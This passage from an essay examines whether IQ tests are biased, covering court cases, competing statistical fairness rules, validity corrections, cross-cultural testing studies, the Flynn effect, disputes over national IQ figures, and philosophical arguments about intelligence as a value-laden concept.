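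The two judges' impressions of particular questions were apparently unreliable. Koh and colleagues also cite several earlier studies in which panels of judges could not pick out the questions that were relatively harder for black children. But two of the three researchers worked for the Chicago Board of Education, which had been the defendant, and their sample was small. Of the 180 children in each group, 63 white children and 46 black children knew the colour of rubies. The odds ratio of 1.57 is large enough for category B but falls just short of statistical significance. The study is good evidence that none of the seven questions was grossly unfair, but it could easily have missed a moderate bias.

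The judges also disagreed about matters that analysing the test questions could not settle. Both accepted that the tests measure skills that children have developed, not innate ability. But Peckham required the state to prove that the tests were suitable for black children, because he considered the special classes a dead end. Grady required the parents to prove that the tests were unfair. He also thought that IQ scores had less influence on placement than Peckham believed, since in one study only 54 per cent of children with scores from 55 to 59 had ended up in special classes. Which side should have to prove its case depends partly on how bad it would be to keep an unfair test or reject a fair one.

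In 1986 Peckham extended his ban on IQ tests to nearly all black children referred for special education. He lifted the extension in 1992 after a group of black parents sued over it (Education Week, 1992). According to Disability Rights California, the state education department no longer directly bans IQ tests when schools assess pupils for specific learning disabilities.

### Jensen's case that the tests were fair

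Arthur Jensen made the most thorough case for the tests in *Bias in Mental Testing* (1980). In 1969 he had caused an uproar by suggesting that genes might partly explain the IQ gap between black and white Americans. In the book he set aside the cause of the gap and examined only whether the tests are valid. He concluded that they work the same way for all English-speaking people born in the United States.

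He had several kinds of evidence. Scores predicted how well both black and white people did at school, at work and in the armed forces. The questions that were hardest for one group were also hardest for the other. The race of the examiner made no significant difference. Black test takers did slightly better on verbal tests than on non-verbal ones, and better on tests full of cultural references than on tests that avoided them. This is the opposite of what we would expect if unfamiliar culture caused the gap. Japanese children outscored white American children by about six points, although they did not share more of the test makers' culture. Among black and white children of the same socioeconomic status, the gap was still 12 points.

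Koh and colleagues report that on one test for job applicants, the difficulties of the questions for black and white applicants correlated at 0.93 in one sample and 0.96 in another. This is strong evidence against the idea that particular questions baffled black test takers. But the correlation would have been just as high if every question had been harder for black applicants by the same amount. And when a test runs from very easy questions to very hard ones, a few unfair questions will barely affect the correlation.

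The 12-point gap that remains after matching children on a few measures of socioeconomic status may still come from differences in their circumstances. Two families with the same income and education may differ in savings, neighbourhood, the quality of local schools and how other people treat them.

The education researcher Lorrie Shepard accepted that bias could not explain the gap, but thought Jensen's evidence did not show that the tests were completely free of bias. This is a fair criticism, since each of his checks could miss some kinds of bias. In 1999 Robert Brown, Cecil Reynolds and Jean Whitaker reviewed the research since Jensen's book and agreed with him that the tests were equally valid for all English-speaking people born in the country.

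Jensen also argued that the gap between black and white Americans tends to be larger on tests with higher loadings on g, and inferred that the groups differ mainly in g. The gaps of 12 points in vocabulary and 2 in coding would fit this pattern as well as they fit Peckham's explanation. But when the psychologist Conor Dolan analysed such data with the kind of model that researchers use to test measurement invariance, he found that a difference in g was only one of several explanations that could account for the scores. James Flynn, a critic of Jensen's, pointed out that a worse environment would also lower scores most on the most complex tasks. Even if the groups did differ in g, that would not show why, and there is a strong scientific consensus against the claim that black and white people differ naturally in intelligence.

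### Two rules for fair prediction

One way to check a test for bias is to compare people's scores with how they later perform. A regression line gives the average later performance of people with each test score. In 1968 the psychologist T. Anne Cleary proposed that a test is fair if the same line fits both groups. If members of one group regularly do better than the line predicts, their scores understate what they can do.

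Suppose that a test has a predictive validity of 0.5 for job performance, and that group B averages one standard deviation lower than group A on the test. If one line fits both groups, predicted performance is 0.5 times the test score. Group B will then average only half a standard deviation lower on the job. Suppose also that an employer hires everyone who scores at or above group A's average, and counts someone as good at the job if they would perform at or above group A's average. Assuming bell curves, the results are:

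| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average test score, in standard deviations | 0 | −1 |
| Average job performance, in standard deviations | 0 | −0.5 |
| People who would be good at the job | 50% | 31% |
| People whom the employer hires | 50% | 16% |
| Share of the good workers whom the employer hires | 67% | 32% |

The test is fair by Cleary's rule, because people with the same score perform equally well on average whichever group they belong to. In 1971, Robert Thorndike, a psychologist at Columbia University, proposed instead that the share of each group that an employer hires should match the share that would succeed. In group A, both figures are 50 per cent. In group B, 31 per cent would succeed but the employer hires 16 per cent, so the selection is unfair by his rule.

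To satisfy Thorndike's rule, the employer would have to lower the minimum score for group B to half a standard deviation below group A's average. The employer would then hire someone from group B with a score of −0.4, whose predicted performance is −0.2, and reject someone from group A with a score of −0.1, whose predicted performance is −0.05. The rejected applicant could reasonably complain that the employer hired someone who was predicted to perform worse.

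Better statistics would not remove this conflict. The gap in outcomes is the gap in scores multiplied by the validity, so it is smaller than the gap in scores unless the test predicts perfectly. In this example, job performance also depends on many things that the test misses, and the groups do not differ in those things. People who care most about treating equal scores equally, or about the expected performance of those hired, will prefer Cleary's rule, while people who care most about whether capable members of both groups get jobs will prefer Thorndike's. They can agree on every number in the table and still disagree about which rule to use, so the choice is a value judgement.

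Cleary's rule can also count a test as biased even though it measures the same thing equally well in both groups. Suppose that the groups' averages are 100 and 85 and that the test has a reliability of 0.8 in each. Because part of any score is luck, the best estimate of a person's true score lies between their actual score and their group's average:

estimate = group average + 0.8 × (score − group average)

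For someone who scores 95, the estimated true score is 96 in group A and 93 in group B. If performance depends on the true score, people from group B will on average perform slightly worse than people from group A with the same test score, so one regression line will not fit both groups. An employer who wanted the most accurate predictions would mark down every applicant from group B, and most people would call that discrimination.

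In the California case, Peckham compared correlations instead of regression lines. In one study, scores on Wechsler's children's test had a correlation with grades of 0.25 for white children and 0.14 for black children. In another, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.20. He concluded that the test would make more mistakes about black children. That worry is legitimate, but different correlations don't show that the test understates anyone's ability. A correlation falls when people's scores are closer together, even if the regression line stays the same. Thorndike, who testified for the state, gave this as part of the explanation for the difference.

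### How well the tests predict job performance

For many years psychologists put the correlation between tests of general mental ability and job performance at about 0.5. Most of the studies behind that figure found much lower correlations, which researchers then corrected upwards. One correction is for range restriction. Employers can observe the job performance only of people they hired. If they hired only high scorers, those people's scores are close together, which lowers the correlation, as it did among Guilford's university students.

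Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that these corrections had often been much too large. If an employer uses a test to hire the top half of applicants, the standard deviation of scores among those hired is 0.6 times that of all applicants, and the correction can raise the correlation by up to 67 per cent. But in many studies, researchers tested existing employees whom the employer had chosen by another method, such as an interview. Unless interview ratings closely track test scores, these employees' scores will be nearly as spread out as the applicants' were. Sackett and colleagues calculate that the right correction is then usually less than 10 per cent, but earlier researchers had applied the large correction to both kinds of study.

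The new estimates for most selection methods were 0.10 to 0.20 lower. The estimate for mental ability tests fell from about 0.51 to 0.31, so scores would account for about 10 per cent of the variation in performance instead of 26 per cent. Structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same questions, ranked as the best predictor. Sackett and colleagues admitted that they had used the faulty methods themselves and taught them to their students.

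Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction, that is the question*, object that not knowing how much the range has shrunk is no reason to assume it hasn't shrunk. They cite evidence that the standard deviation of mental ability scores among employees is typically about 0.7 times that among applicants. They also cite large reviews that found similar correlations whether researchers tested applicants or existing employees, which would be surprising if restriction were much greater in the studies that tested applicants.

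The choice of correction can change the result a lot. With the usual formula, an observed correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.28 if the ratio of standard deviations is 0.9, and 0.35 if it is 0.7. Oh and colleagues reasonably object to treating all studies of employees alike, and would estimate the applicants' spread from national figures for the workforce. But this requires an assumption about who applies for each job. The true figure will remain uncertain until more employers publish data on their applicants.

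Lower validity also worsens the conflict between Cleary's and Thorndike's rules. If the validity in the earlier example were 0.31 instead of 0.5, 38 per cent of group B would be good at the job, but an employer with a single minimum score would still hire only 16 per cent of the group.

### When the outcome is biased too

Checks on prediction assume that the outcome is a fair measure of what people did. In the California case, the two sides disagreed about which outcome to use. Witnesses for the black children objected to achievement tests because they contain much the same questions as IQ tests, so the scores are bound to correlate. Some of the state's experts considered grades too subjective. Peckham chose grades because schools use them to judge performance. He refused to count how children did after moving to special classes, because those classes taught less academic material and the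 children were bound to fall behind.

Supervisors' ratings raise the same problem. Suppose two groups are equally able and work equally well. A biased test lowers group B's scores by one standard deviation, and prejudiced supervisors lower its ratings by half a standard deviation. If the test has a validity of 0.5 within each group, the same regression line will fit both groups. An analyst would see the same test scores and performance figures as in the earlier example, and would conclude that the test was fair by Cleary's rule.

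If the supervisors are prejudiced against group B and the test is fair, members of group B will get lower ratings than their scores predict. An analyst who trusted the ratings would conclude that the test favours group B. Researchers correct validity figures for inconsistency between supervisors, but this deals only with random error. The correction cannot remove a prejudice that all the supervisors share, and it may hide the problem, since prejudiced supervisors can agree closely with each other.

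Researchers can sometimes use outcomes that do not depend on anyone's opinion, such as the number of parts a machinist produces or the sales an employee makes. But a salesperson will sell less if their manager gives them a poor district. Such outcomes also leave out much of what makes someone good at a job, such as training new colleagues or preventing accidents, so somebody still has to decide which results should count.

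## What happens when tests are taken to other cultures

When psychologists take a test abroad, they usually have to translate it, and this can affect scores even on a task that seems almost free of culture, such as repeating digits. In 1980, N. C. Ellis and R. A. Hennelly reported that people fluent in both Welsh and English could repeat longer strings of digits in English, because the Welsh digit names take longer to say. A child tested in Welsh and scored on English norms would therefore seem to have a slightly worse memory than they really did.

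### What the tester seems to want

The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed villagers in Central Asia in 1931 and 1932, while the government was opening schools and forcing farmers into collectives. In one task, he showed people pictures of a hammer, a saw, a hatchet and a log, and asked which one didn't belong. People who have been to school usually take out the log, because the other three are tools. Many illiterate villagers refused to take out anything, saying the tools were no use without wood. When Luria mentioned a man who had taken out the log, one villager answered that the man probably had plenty of firewood. About four-fifths of the 26 illiterate villagers grouped things only by how people use them together, while all 12 of the young people who had spent a year or two at school grouped them by kind.

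He also told them that all bears in the far north, where there is snow, are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. He then asked what colour the bears there were. Villagers often answered that they had never been there and could not say, or that he should ask someone who had.

Luria concluded that schooling and collective work had changed how people reasoned. The villagers did answer differently, but they may have been able to draw the conclusion he wanted and seen no reason to. A man who argues that he can speak only about what he has seen, and so cannot speak about these bears because he hasn't seen them, has made a valid deduction. Villagers may also have been wary of vouching to strangers from Moscow for things they didn't know.

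The American psychologist Michael Cole and his colleagues found clearer evidence that people may have an ability without showing it. They asked Kpelle rice farmers in Liberia to sort 20 objects, five each of foods, tools, containers and clothing. The farmers tended to group things that people use together, such as a knife and an orange, and said that a wise man would do it this way. Eventually the exasperated researchers asked how a fool would do it. The farmers then sorted the objects into the four categories, which the researchers had counted as the intelligent answer.

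This story is an anecdote, so we can't tell from it how many Kpelle farmers could have sorted by kind. But it shows that some people who "failed" the task had the ability it was meant to test and just didn't share the tester's idea of a clever answer. Clearer instructions would help, but many IQ questions deliberately leave people to work out which rule the test maker has in mind, and people who have been to school have had years of practice at this.

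### Familiar materials and ten minutes of practice

Robert Serpell, a psychologist who worked in Zambia, asked Zambian and English children to copy patterns in several materials. The English children did better with pencil and paper, and the Zambian children did better when bending the patterns out of wire, which many Zambian boys used to make toy cars. The two groups did about equally well at modelling in clay and at copying the position of someone's hands.

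If Serpell had used only paper, he might have concluded that English children were better at perceiving shapes. Most likely, each group did best with the material it had practised with. A general difference in ability, or in willingness to try, can't explain why each group beat the other in one material.

Similar differences appear within one country. *Cultural Explorations of Human Intelligence Around the World* (Sternberg, 2002) describes research on Brazilian street children who did the arithmetic they needed to run their small businesses, but often could not do the same arithmetic when it was presented as school problems. They did worse as the problems became more abstract.

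Sternberg and his colleagues also measured how brief teaching affects test scores. They gave 358 schoolchildren near Bagamoyo in Tanzania three reasoning tasks, including a sorting task and a game of Twenty Questions. They then taught the children relevant skills for five to ten minutes per task and tested them again. A comparison group of 100 children took the tests twice without any teaching. The first and second scores correlated at about 0.8 in the comparison group but only about 0.3 among the children who had been taught, so the teaching had largely changed how those children ranked against each other.

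The children who gained most may have been the quickest learners, and learning quickly is arguably part of intelligence. If so, this suggests that the first score was a poor measure, since it largely missed this difference between them. The second score better predicted how the children did on other mental tasks. Testing these children only once would have given each of them a precise-looking score that depended heavily on how used they were to tests.

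### Herbal medicine in a Kenyan village

*The relationship between academic and practical intelligence* (Sternberg, 2001) reports a test of knowledge that mattered in a village in western Kenya. Most children there had parasitic infections, and they treated themselves or others with herbal medicines about once a week. The researchers asked 85 children aged 12 to 15 what these medicines were, where they came from, what they were for and how much to take. The children also took Raven's matrices (a test of reasoning with abstract patterns) and vocabulary tests in English and in Dholuo, their own language.

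Knowledge of the medicines did not correlate with the reasoning scores, but children who knew more about the medicines tended to know fewer words. The pattern remained after controlling for the families' socioeconomic status. Sternberg's explanation is that families expected their children to farm, and that learning what a farmer needs to know left them less time for schoolwork.

He concludes more broadly that the general factor may reflect Western schooling more than the mind. Western schools teach everyone many subjects at once, so a child who does well at school gets better at all of them. An apprentice who learns a single trade would not show the same pattern.

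The study is too small to support this. With 85 children, a true correlation of about 0.2 could easily appear as zero. Defenders of g can also point out that a knowledge test indicates general ability only among people who have had similar chances to learn. Among children who all hear the same words, the quicker ones learn more of them. In this village, some families taught their children about plants and others encouraged schoolwork, so what a child knew depended largely on their family. Sternberg answers that the same is true of every IQ test, because all of them measure skills that people have developed. If he is right, the village results are a reason for caution when comparing people with different upbringings, whether or not a general factor exists.

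The American psychologist Russell Warne, commenting on the document annotation website Hypothes.is, notes that a second paper about the village apparently used the same children, although neither paper mentioned this. The two papers are therefore not independent evidence. He adds that the second paper's correlation table is mathematically faulty. Such a fault can mean that the figures contradict each other. For example, if test A correlates at 0.9 with both B and C, then B and C cannot be uncorrelated. The fault can also have a more innocent cause, such as including a total together with its parts. It is not in the paper on herbal medicine, but it is a reason to want someone else to repeat the work.

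The villagers' own idea of intelligence was broader than what the tests measured. Dholuo has four main words for it: *rieko* (knowledge and skill), *luoro* (respect), *paro* (initiative) and *winjo* (understanding how to handle practical problems). When adults, teachers and other children rated the children on these qualities, only the *rieko* ratings correlated with scores on conventional tests and school results.

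### Tests without words

One way to reduce the influence of culture on a test is to remove words and facts. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, which the British psychologist John Raven published in 1938, the test taker sees a grid of abstract figures with one missing and chooses the figure that completes the pattern. For instance, the number of lines might increase along each row while the shape around them changes down each column. Cattell built a test from similar puzzles. He first called such tests "culture-free", but later chose the more modest name "Culture Fair".

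These tests still require people to treat marks on paper as a puzzle, look for a rule along rows and columns, and believe that exactly one answer is right, even though they don't require knowing what C.O.D. means. Sternberg says the design of Cattell's test reduces the influence of language and education, but that no test eliminates it.

The strongest evidence against culture-free testing came from comparing generations within the same country. Scores rose in many countries throughout the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it. Scores rose most on tests of abstract reasoning such as Raven's, but if culture mainly affected tests of words and facts, scores on those tests should have changed most. Sternberg puts the rise at about 9 points per generation.

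In the Netherlands, the average score of young men called up for military service rose by about 20 IQ points on Raven's matrices between 1952 and 1982. By the standards of 1982, the average conscript of 1952 would have scored 80. If scores followed a bell curve, about a quarter of the 1952 conscripts would have scored below 70, a common threshold for intellectual disability. Nobody thinks that a quarter of young Dutchmen in 1952 were intellectually disabled. Genes cannot change that much in 30 years, so something in the environment must have raised the scores.

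This refutes the idea that a wordless test measures an ability that culture cannot affect. But it doesn't quite show that the test is unfair, because better food or schooling might have improved people's reasoning, and scores on an accurate test would then rise. To decide whether the test is unfair, we need to know whether equally able people from different generations get the same scores.

In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004) checked this with five data sets. Three were Dutch: Wechsler's adult test from 1967 to 1999, a test of various aptitudes from 1984 to 1995, and a children's test from 1982 to 1993. The other two were Estonian and Danish results that other researchers had published. Suppose a generation gains 0.4 standard deviations in an ability, and each standard deviation adds 8 points to each of two subtests. If the test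 works the same way in both generations, both subtests should go up by 3.2 points. If one goes up by 7 instead, the gain in ability cannot explain the extra 3.8 points.

They found that some subtests, though not all, had changed in this way, so measurement invariance failed. If test scores can change their meaning within one country in a decade or two, we should not assume that they mean the same thing in two countries with different languages and schools. Part of the rise may still be a real gain in reasoning.

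More recent results are mixed. In German-speaking samples that took Raven's matrices in 2001, 2011, 2018 and 2024, scores did not change for the first decade and then rose, and in this case the generations were comparable. SHARE-ERIC's *Europe's older adults are getting smarter each generation* describes a 2026 study in which older Europeans improved from one generation to the next, but unevenly across abilities, so the gains did not seem to reflect a rise in g. SHARE-ERIC, which runs the survey behind the study, suggests that people got better at the particular things they needed to do in their surroundings.

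Flynn came to a similar view and used Luria's interviews to explain it. Modern schools and jobs teach people to sort things into abstract categories and to reason about situations they have never seen. On this view, our great-grandparents were not stupid, but many of them would have thought about the log as Luria's villagers did.

### The effect of a year at school

Schooling is the easiest of these influences to measure. In 2018, the psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 sets of data on more than 600,000 people. They used three kinds of study, each of which tries to avoid the problem that people who score higher tend to stay at school longer anyway:

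| How the studies isolated the effect of schooling | IQ points per extra year |
|---|---|
| They compared people who had the same earlier test score but different amounts of schooling | 1.2 |
| They used a change in the law that kept pupils at school longer | 2.1 |
| They compared children of nearly the same age who fell on either side of the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 |

The third figure is probably largest because the researchers tested children while they were still at school and the lessons were fresh. The second may be the best guide to lasting effects, since most people in those studies took the tests as adults.

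Suppose adults in one country averaged 12 years of school and adults in another averaged five. At 2.1 points per year, schooling alone would produce a gap of about 15 points, as large as the gap the American courts argued about. This is a rough calculation, because most of the studies come from rich countries and a year in an overcrowded school may teach less. The first few years may also matter more than later ones. But it shows that two countries could differ widely in their scores even if their children started out with the same potential.

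### A general factor in 31 countries

Psychologists who think intelligence is universal can accept that culture changes people's scores and still hold that mental abilities are correlated everywhere. If Sternberg is right that Western schooling creates the general factor, that factor should be missing or weak in many places where such schooling is less common.

Warne and his colleague Cassidy Burningham looked for a general factor in data that other researchers had already collected, and published the results in *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations* (2019). They chose countries that were neither Western nor industrialised, reasoning that a Western artefact would be least likely to appear there. The data covered 50,103 people in 97 samples from Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa and Asia, according to Warne's article for Riot IQ, *Is Intelligence Just A Western Concept?* (2025). In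 71 samples, the analysis produced a single factor. In the other 26 it produced several factors, but 23 of these samples had a general factor above them. A general factor therefore appeared in 94 of the 97 samples, or 96.9 per cent. On average it accounted for 45.9 per cent of the variation, about as much as in Western samples.

A later study of adults in Ecuador, *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations*, is consistent with this. Its 217 participants took 11 tests, and all 55 correlations between the tests were positive.

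The count of 94 is less impressive than it sounds, because any table of positive correlations yields a first component on which every test counts positively. The important finding is that the correlations were positive in so many places, which is good evidence against the idea that only Western cultures produce them. This does not fully answer Sternberg, because researchers chose the tests, and few resembled his test of herbal medicine. Many of the people tested had presumably also been to school. A better check would compare people with and without schooling in the same community, using tasks that the community values.

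Even if the general factor were the same everywhere, average scores might not be comparable between countries, because a disadvantage that affects everyone in a country equally does not change the correlations within that country. If unfamiliar instructions lowered every test taker's score in Zambia by 10 points, the factor would look the same, but the country's average would be 10 points too low.

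Researchers made this mistake when they compared Dutch children with children from immigrant families on a Dutch intelligence test. They reported that the test had little bias, but they had checked only how strongly each subtest depended on ability, not whether equally able children in the two groups would get the same score. A later analysis of the same data included the second check and found severe bias. Some of the immigrants' children were less fluent in Dutch, which would lower their scores on subtests that depend on language.

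Warne and Burningham warned that their results do not permit comparisons between countries. In a release from Utah Valley University, where they did the work, Warne concluded only that it is possible in theory to create tests that work well in many cultures. That inference is reasonable, but someone would still have to build such a test and check in each country that equal scores mean equal ability.

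### The dispute over national IQ figures

In 2002, the British psychologist Richard Lynn and the Finnish political scientist Tatu Vanhanen published an average IQ for each of 185 countries and reported that the averages correlated with income per person. Lynn called himself a "scientific racist", but the quality of his data is a separate question.

Warne (2022) explains in *National Mean IQ Estimates* how Lynn and David Becker produced the 2019 version. They collected studies that had given an intelligence test to some group in a country, converted the results to the IQ scale, adjusted them for the Flynn effect and set the British average at 100. They also converted results from international school tests into IQ scores. This gave them figures for 149 countries. They had no data for another 52, so they averaged the scores of neighbouring countries, weighted by the length of the shared border.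 For example, a country with borders of 600, 300 and 100 kilometres with neighbours scoring 90, 80 and 100 would get a score of 88.

Some of the measured figures are hardly better. Warne's *Average IQ by Country* reports that Angola's came from 19 people and Eritrea's from children in orphanages. Some countries' figures also depend greatly on the method. Egypt and Vietnam each have estimates that differ by more than 20 points, mainly because school tests and intelligence tests gave different results.

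In his 2022 article, Warne defended a middle position. He argued that averaging several studies is normal, and that Lynn and Becker had documented their samples in detail and dropped many of the worst ones. He also pointed out that a score can be valid for one purpose and not for another, so calling the whole data set valid or invalid makes little sense. In the more recent article, written as chief scientist of Riot IQ, he refuses to print a ranking and says that reliable averages for individual countries do not exist.

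In 2010, the psychologist Jelte Wicherts, who led the study of generations, and two colleagues reviewed the data from sub-Saharan Africa. Using stated rules for including studies, they arrived at an average IQ of about 82. Lynn and Vanhanen had put it below 70, which would mean that about half the adults there fell under the usual threshold for intellectual disability. That is hard to reconcile with the farms and businesses they run and the several languages many of them speak. Wicherts and his colleagues could not reproduce the lower figure, and they called Lynn's way of selecting samples "unsystematic".

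Even this higher figure does not measure how intelligent Africans are compared with Europeans, since nobody had shown that the tests worked the same way in both places. The figure is also close to the 80 that Dutch conscripts of 1952 would have scored by the standards of 1982. So a gap of this size can appear between two generations of the same nation and close within 30 years.

Rebecca Sear, a psychologist at Brunel University of London, wants journals to retract every paper that relies on the national figures. She says in Retraction Watch's *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of ‘fundamentally flawed’ database* that the errors are systematic, because samples from some countries contain too many rural people and children. Systematic errors can create correlations across countries, whereas random errors usually weaken them. If the samples from poor countries are the least representative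 and their scores are too low as a result, low scores will correlate with anything common in poor countries, such as disease. Borrowing figures from neighbouring countries causes a similar problem, because neighbours also tend to have similar climates and diseases.

A 2010 paper in *Proceedings of the Royal Society B* used Lynn and Vanhanen's data to argue that infectious disease was the best predictor of national IQ. The journal retracted it in 2024, as Retraction Watch's *Do some IQ data need a 'public health warning?'* (2024) reports. In November 2025, *Cross-Cultural Research* retracted a 2023 paper on gender inequality after a second round of peer review, with the author's agreement. By then, Sear had written to 18 journals and listed 174 studies that used the data, but her complaints had led to only these two retractions.

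The publisher Elsevier provides access to over 100 of Lynn's papers, including several versions of the national figures. In *IQ papers of British 'race scientist' under review after calls for retraction*, Devlin and Pegg (2024) reported that Elsevier was reviewing these papers. Late in 2025, Elsevier told Retraction Watch that outside scientists were helping it reach a consensus on the flaws in the data and that this work was nearly finished.

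Sear has the stronger case against papers whose conclusions depend on the national averages. Warne is right that averaging test scores across a country is not absurd in itself. A researcher could do it properly with representative samples and a test that had passed the checks for comparability. But 19 people cannot represent Angola, however carefully the sample is documented, and averaging cannot correct an error that most of the samples share.

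## Whether "intelligence" is itself a term of praise

People argue so bitterly over national IQ figures partly because calling someone less intelligent is an insult as well as a description. A faulty table of average grip strengths would not have led anyone to write to 18 journals, as the IQ figures did. If the word "intelligent" always carries such a judgement, psychologists may have to decide which abilities are worth having before they can measure intelligence.

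### Describing and praising at once

Philosophers call a concept thick if it describes and evaluates at the same time. To call a man cruel is to say that he willingly causes suffering, and also to condemn him. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li give the example of "open-minded", which describes how someone responds to new evidence and praises them for it. They also cite "health", which the World Health Organization defines as complete physical, mental and social well-being. They count "intelligent" as thick too, as does the philosopher Stephen Cave. In *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), he adds that people valued intelligence less in the eighteenth century, when hard work and thrift ranked above it.

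"Intelligent" praises ability rather than character, since we can call a swindler intelligent without approving of him. A word of praise can still describe something we can measure without value judgements. Coaches praise sprinters for being fast, but someone who thinks running is a waste of time would record the same times. "Intelligent" is different if our values affect which abilities count. Binet ranked a girl with a remarkable memory low because he cared more about judgement, which suggests that they do.

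A psychologist could reply that describing intelligence can be separated from praising it, since she can list abilities such as vocabulary, reasoning and memory, measure them, and leave the praise to other people. This works once she has a list. But if someone asks her to add the ability to understand other people, she needs a reason to accept or refuse, and "it isn't one of the abilities we value" would bring the praise back in. Correlations with the other tests don't settle whether that ability belongs on the list.

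### Anderson's argument

The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has a more general argument, which she made in a 1995 paper called *Knowledge, Human Interests, and Objectivity in Feminist Epistemology*. It goes roughly like this:

1. Researchers do not want just any truths. There are endlessly many, and most of them, such as the number of commas in a telephone directory, are not worth finding out. Researchers want significant truths.
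2. Whether a truth is significant depends on the question someone is asking.
3. People ask questions because of their interests, many of which are practical or moral.
4. An account can be biased even if every statement in it is true, because it can leave out facts that matter to the question.
5. So to judge whether an account is biased, we have to judge which facts matter, and this depends partly on the values that led someone to ask the question.

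For example, an error-free list of schools' exam results is a fair answer to parents who ask which school gets the best results, but a biased one for parents who ask where their child would learn most, because it leaves out how much the pupils knew when they arrived.

Anderson discussed IQ research in a later chapter, *Situated Knowledge and the Interplay of Value Judgments and Evidence* (2002), which defends the view that science neither is nor should be neutral among social and political values. Applied to IQ, the argument continues:

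6. "Intelligent" is a thick concept, so to ask how intelligent someone is is partly to ask how much they have of the mental abilities worth having.
7. A test that leaves out one of those abilities gives a biased answer to this question, however accurately it measures the others.
8. So to judge whether an intelligence test is biased in this sense, we have to judge which mental abilities are worth having.

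The objection that "intelligence" is a term of praise is different from the charge of cultural bias, and it could be true of a test that works identically in every group. It depends heavily on step 6. If a school asks only which pupils will struggle to follow next year's lessons, the facts determine which abilities belong in the test, and nobody has to decide which abilities are worth having in general.

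According to Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, Anderson also follows Gould in thinking there is a case that politics influenced the dispute between Spearman and Thurstone. One general factor suits people who believe in a single social hierarchy of ability, and several factors suit people who don't. This may help explain why the two sides cared so much, but it doesn't show which was right. The later comparisons of test batteries are better evidence about that.

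### Where values enter the measurement

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li build on Anderson's work in their discussion of IQ tests and AI benchmarks. They argue that values enter when test makers select tasks, when they choose a standard of validity, and when the scores change the people who receive them.

Test makers choose tasks according to what the test is for. A hospital screening for dementia, for example, needs the easy tasks that are dropped from tests meant to rank healthy people. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li add that even a perfectly objective g would not settle which broad abilities there are. Researchers still disagree about how many there are and what to call them, and many of the decisions schools and doctors make are about abilities at this level.

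We also have to choose a standard of validity, because a test can be valid in one way and not in another. It might agree closely with older tests but reveal little about how people cope outside the examination room. We still have to choose even if we consider only prediction. Suppose one test correlates at 0.5 with school grades and 0.2 with how well people manage their money, while another correlates at 0.35 with both. Which test is better depends on how much we care about each outcome.

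Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li call the third problem path dependence. Suppose two pupils are equally able, but luck gives one a score of 98 and the other 102, and their school sends everyone above 100 to a faster class. If that class raises pupils' ability by two points a year more than the ordinary one, the two pupils' abilities will differ by eight points after four years. A researcher looking at the records will find that the early test correctly predicted who would do better, although the school created the difference. Teachers' expectations can have a similar effect if they discourage some pupils from trying. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li also mention stereotype threat, the idea that people do worse on a test when something reminds them that others expect their group to do badly. The evidence for this effect is weaker than it once seemed, because some large later studies have not found it.

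Path dependence is a weaker example of a value judgement than the other two, because it is a causal process that researchers can measure. They could compare pupils who scored just below 100 with pupils who scored just above. If the faster class made the difference, later results should jump at the cut-off. Otherwise, they should rise smoothly. But someone still has to decide whether to keep using scores in a way that widens the gap between pupils.

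### The cost of errors

Evidence can't prove for certain that a test is fair, so researchers have to decide how much evidence is enough. That decision should depend on how much harm would come from accepting an unfair test and how much from rejecting a fair one. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, and Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li conclude from it that intelligence researchers should consider the social consequences of error when they set their standards of evidence.

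Suppose a school is deciding whether to move a child to a special class, and the evidence gives a probability p that the child needs it. Moving a child who doesn't need it does an amount of harm M, and failing to move a child who does need it does an amount of harm L. The expected harm of moving the child is (1 − p) × M, and the expected harm of not moving the child is p × L. Moving the child is therefore better only if:

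p > M ÷ (M + L)

If placing a child in the class wrongly is as bad as missing a child who needs it, the school should move any child who is more likely than not to need it. Judge Peckham thought the Californian classes were a dead end. If a wrong placement there was four times as bad as a missed one, the school should have moved a child only when the probability that the child needed the class was at least 0.8.

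In this example the psychologist can stay out of the argument about harm by reporting p and letting the school decide. But researchers sometimes have to make a similar decision before they can report a result. In the Chicago study of suspect questions, if the question about rubies had been equally hard for both groups, a gap at least as large as the one found would have arisen by chance about 5.1 per cent of the time. This is just above the 5 per cent limit researchers usually use for statistical significance. With a limit of 10 per cent, the question would have counted as harder for black children. Someone who thinks it worse to keep an unfair question than to lose a fair one has a reason to prefer the looser limit.

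Researchers can avoid part of this problem by publishing the counts, so that readers can apply whatever limit they like. But researchers also have to decide which records are too unreliable to use, how to treat children who didn't finish, and when they have tested enough people. Nobody can report what the results would have been under every combination of these decisions.

### Haack's reply

The British philosopher Susan Haack accepts that values influence which questions researchers ask, but denies that they should influence the answers. It would be good if a disease were harmless, but that isn't evidence that it is. Likewise, someone who hopes that two groups have equal ability and someone who hopes that they don't should reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

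She is right about this, and Anderson's allies largely agree. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li say that once people have used their values to choose the tasks and the standard of validity, only considerations that bear on the truth should decide the result. Anderson's own proposal for IQ research follows this rule. She wants researchers to ask what members of every group need to develop their full potential, and what stands in their way. Concern for justice motivates the question, but the answer depends on the facts and could be unwelcome to the people who asked.

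The remaining disagreement is about definitions. If a test maker leaves out the ability to understand other people, Haack can say that he has chosen to ask a different question. That is fair if he reports only that Ana did better than Ben on certain tasks, but if he reports that Ana is more intelligent, his choice of tasks has affected his answer to the broader question.

Haack's rule therefore supports neutrality in execution, since it forbids anyone to adjust results to suit their hopes. It also requires evidence, not good intentions, to settle whether a score means the same thing in different groups, although how much evidence is enough may depend on how harmful an error would be. The rule cannot make a measure neutral in definition, because it allows values to decide which questions researchers ask.

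### Dropping the word

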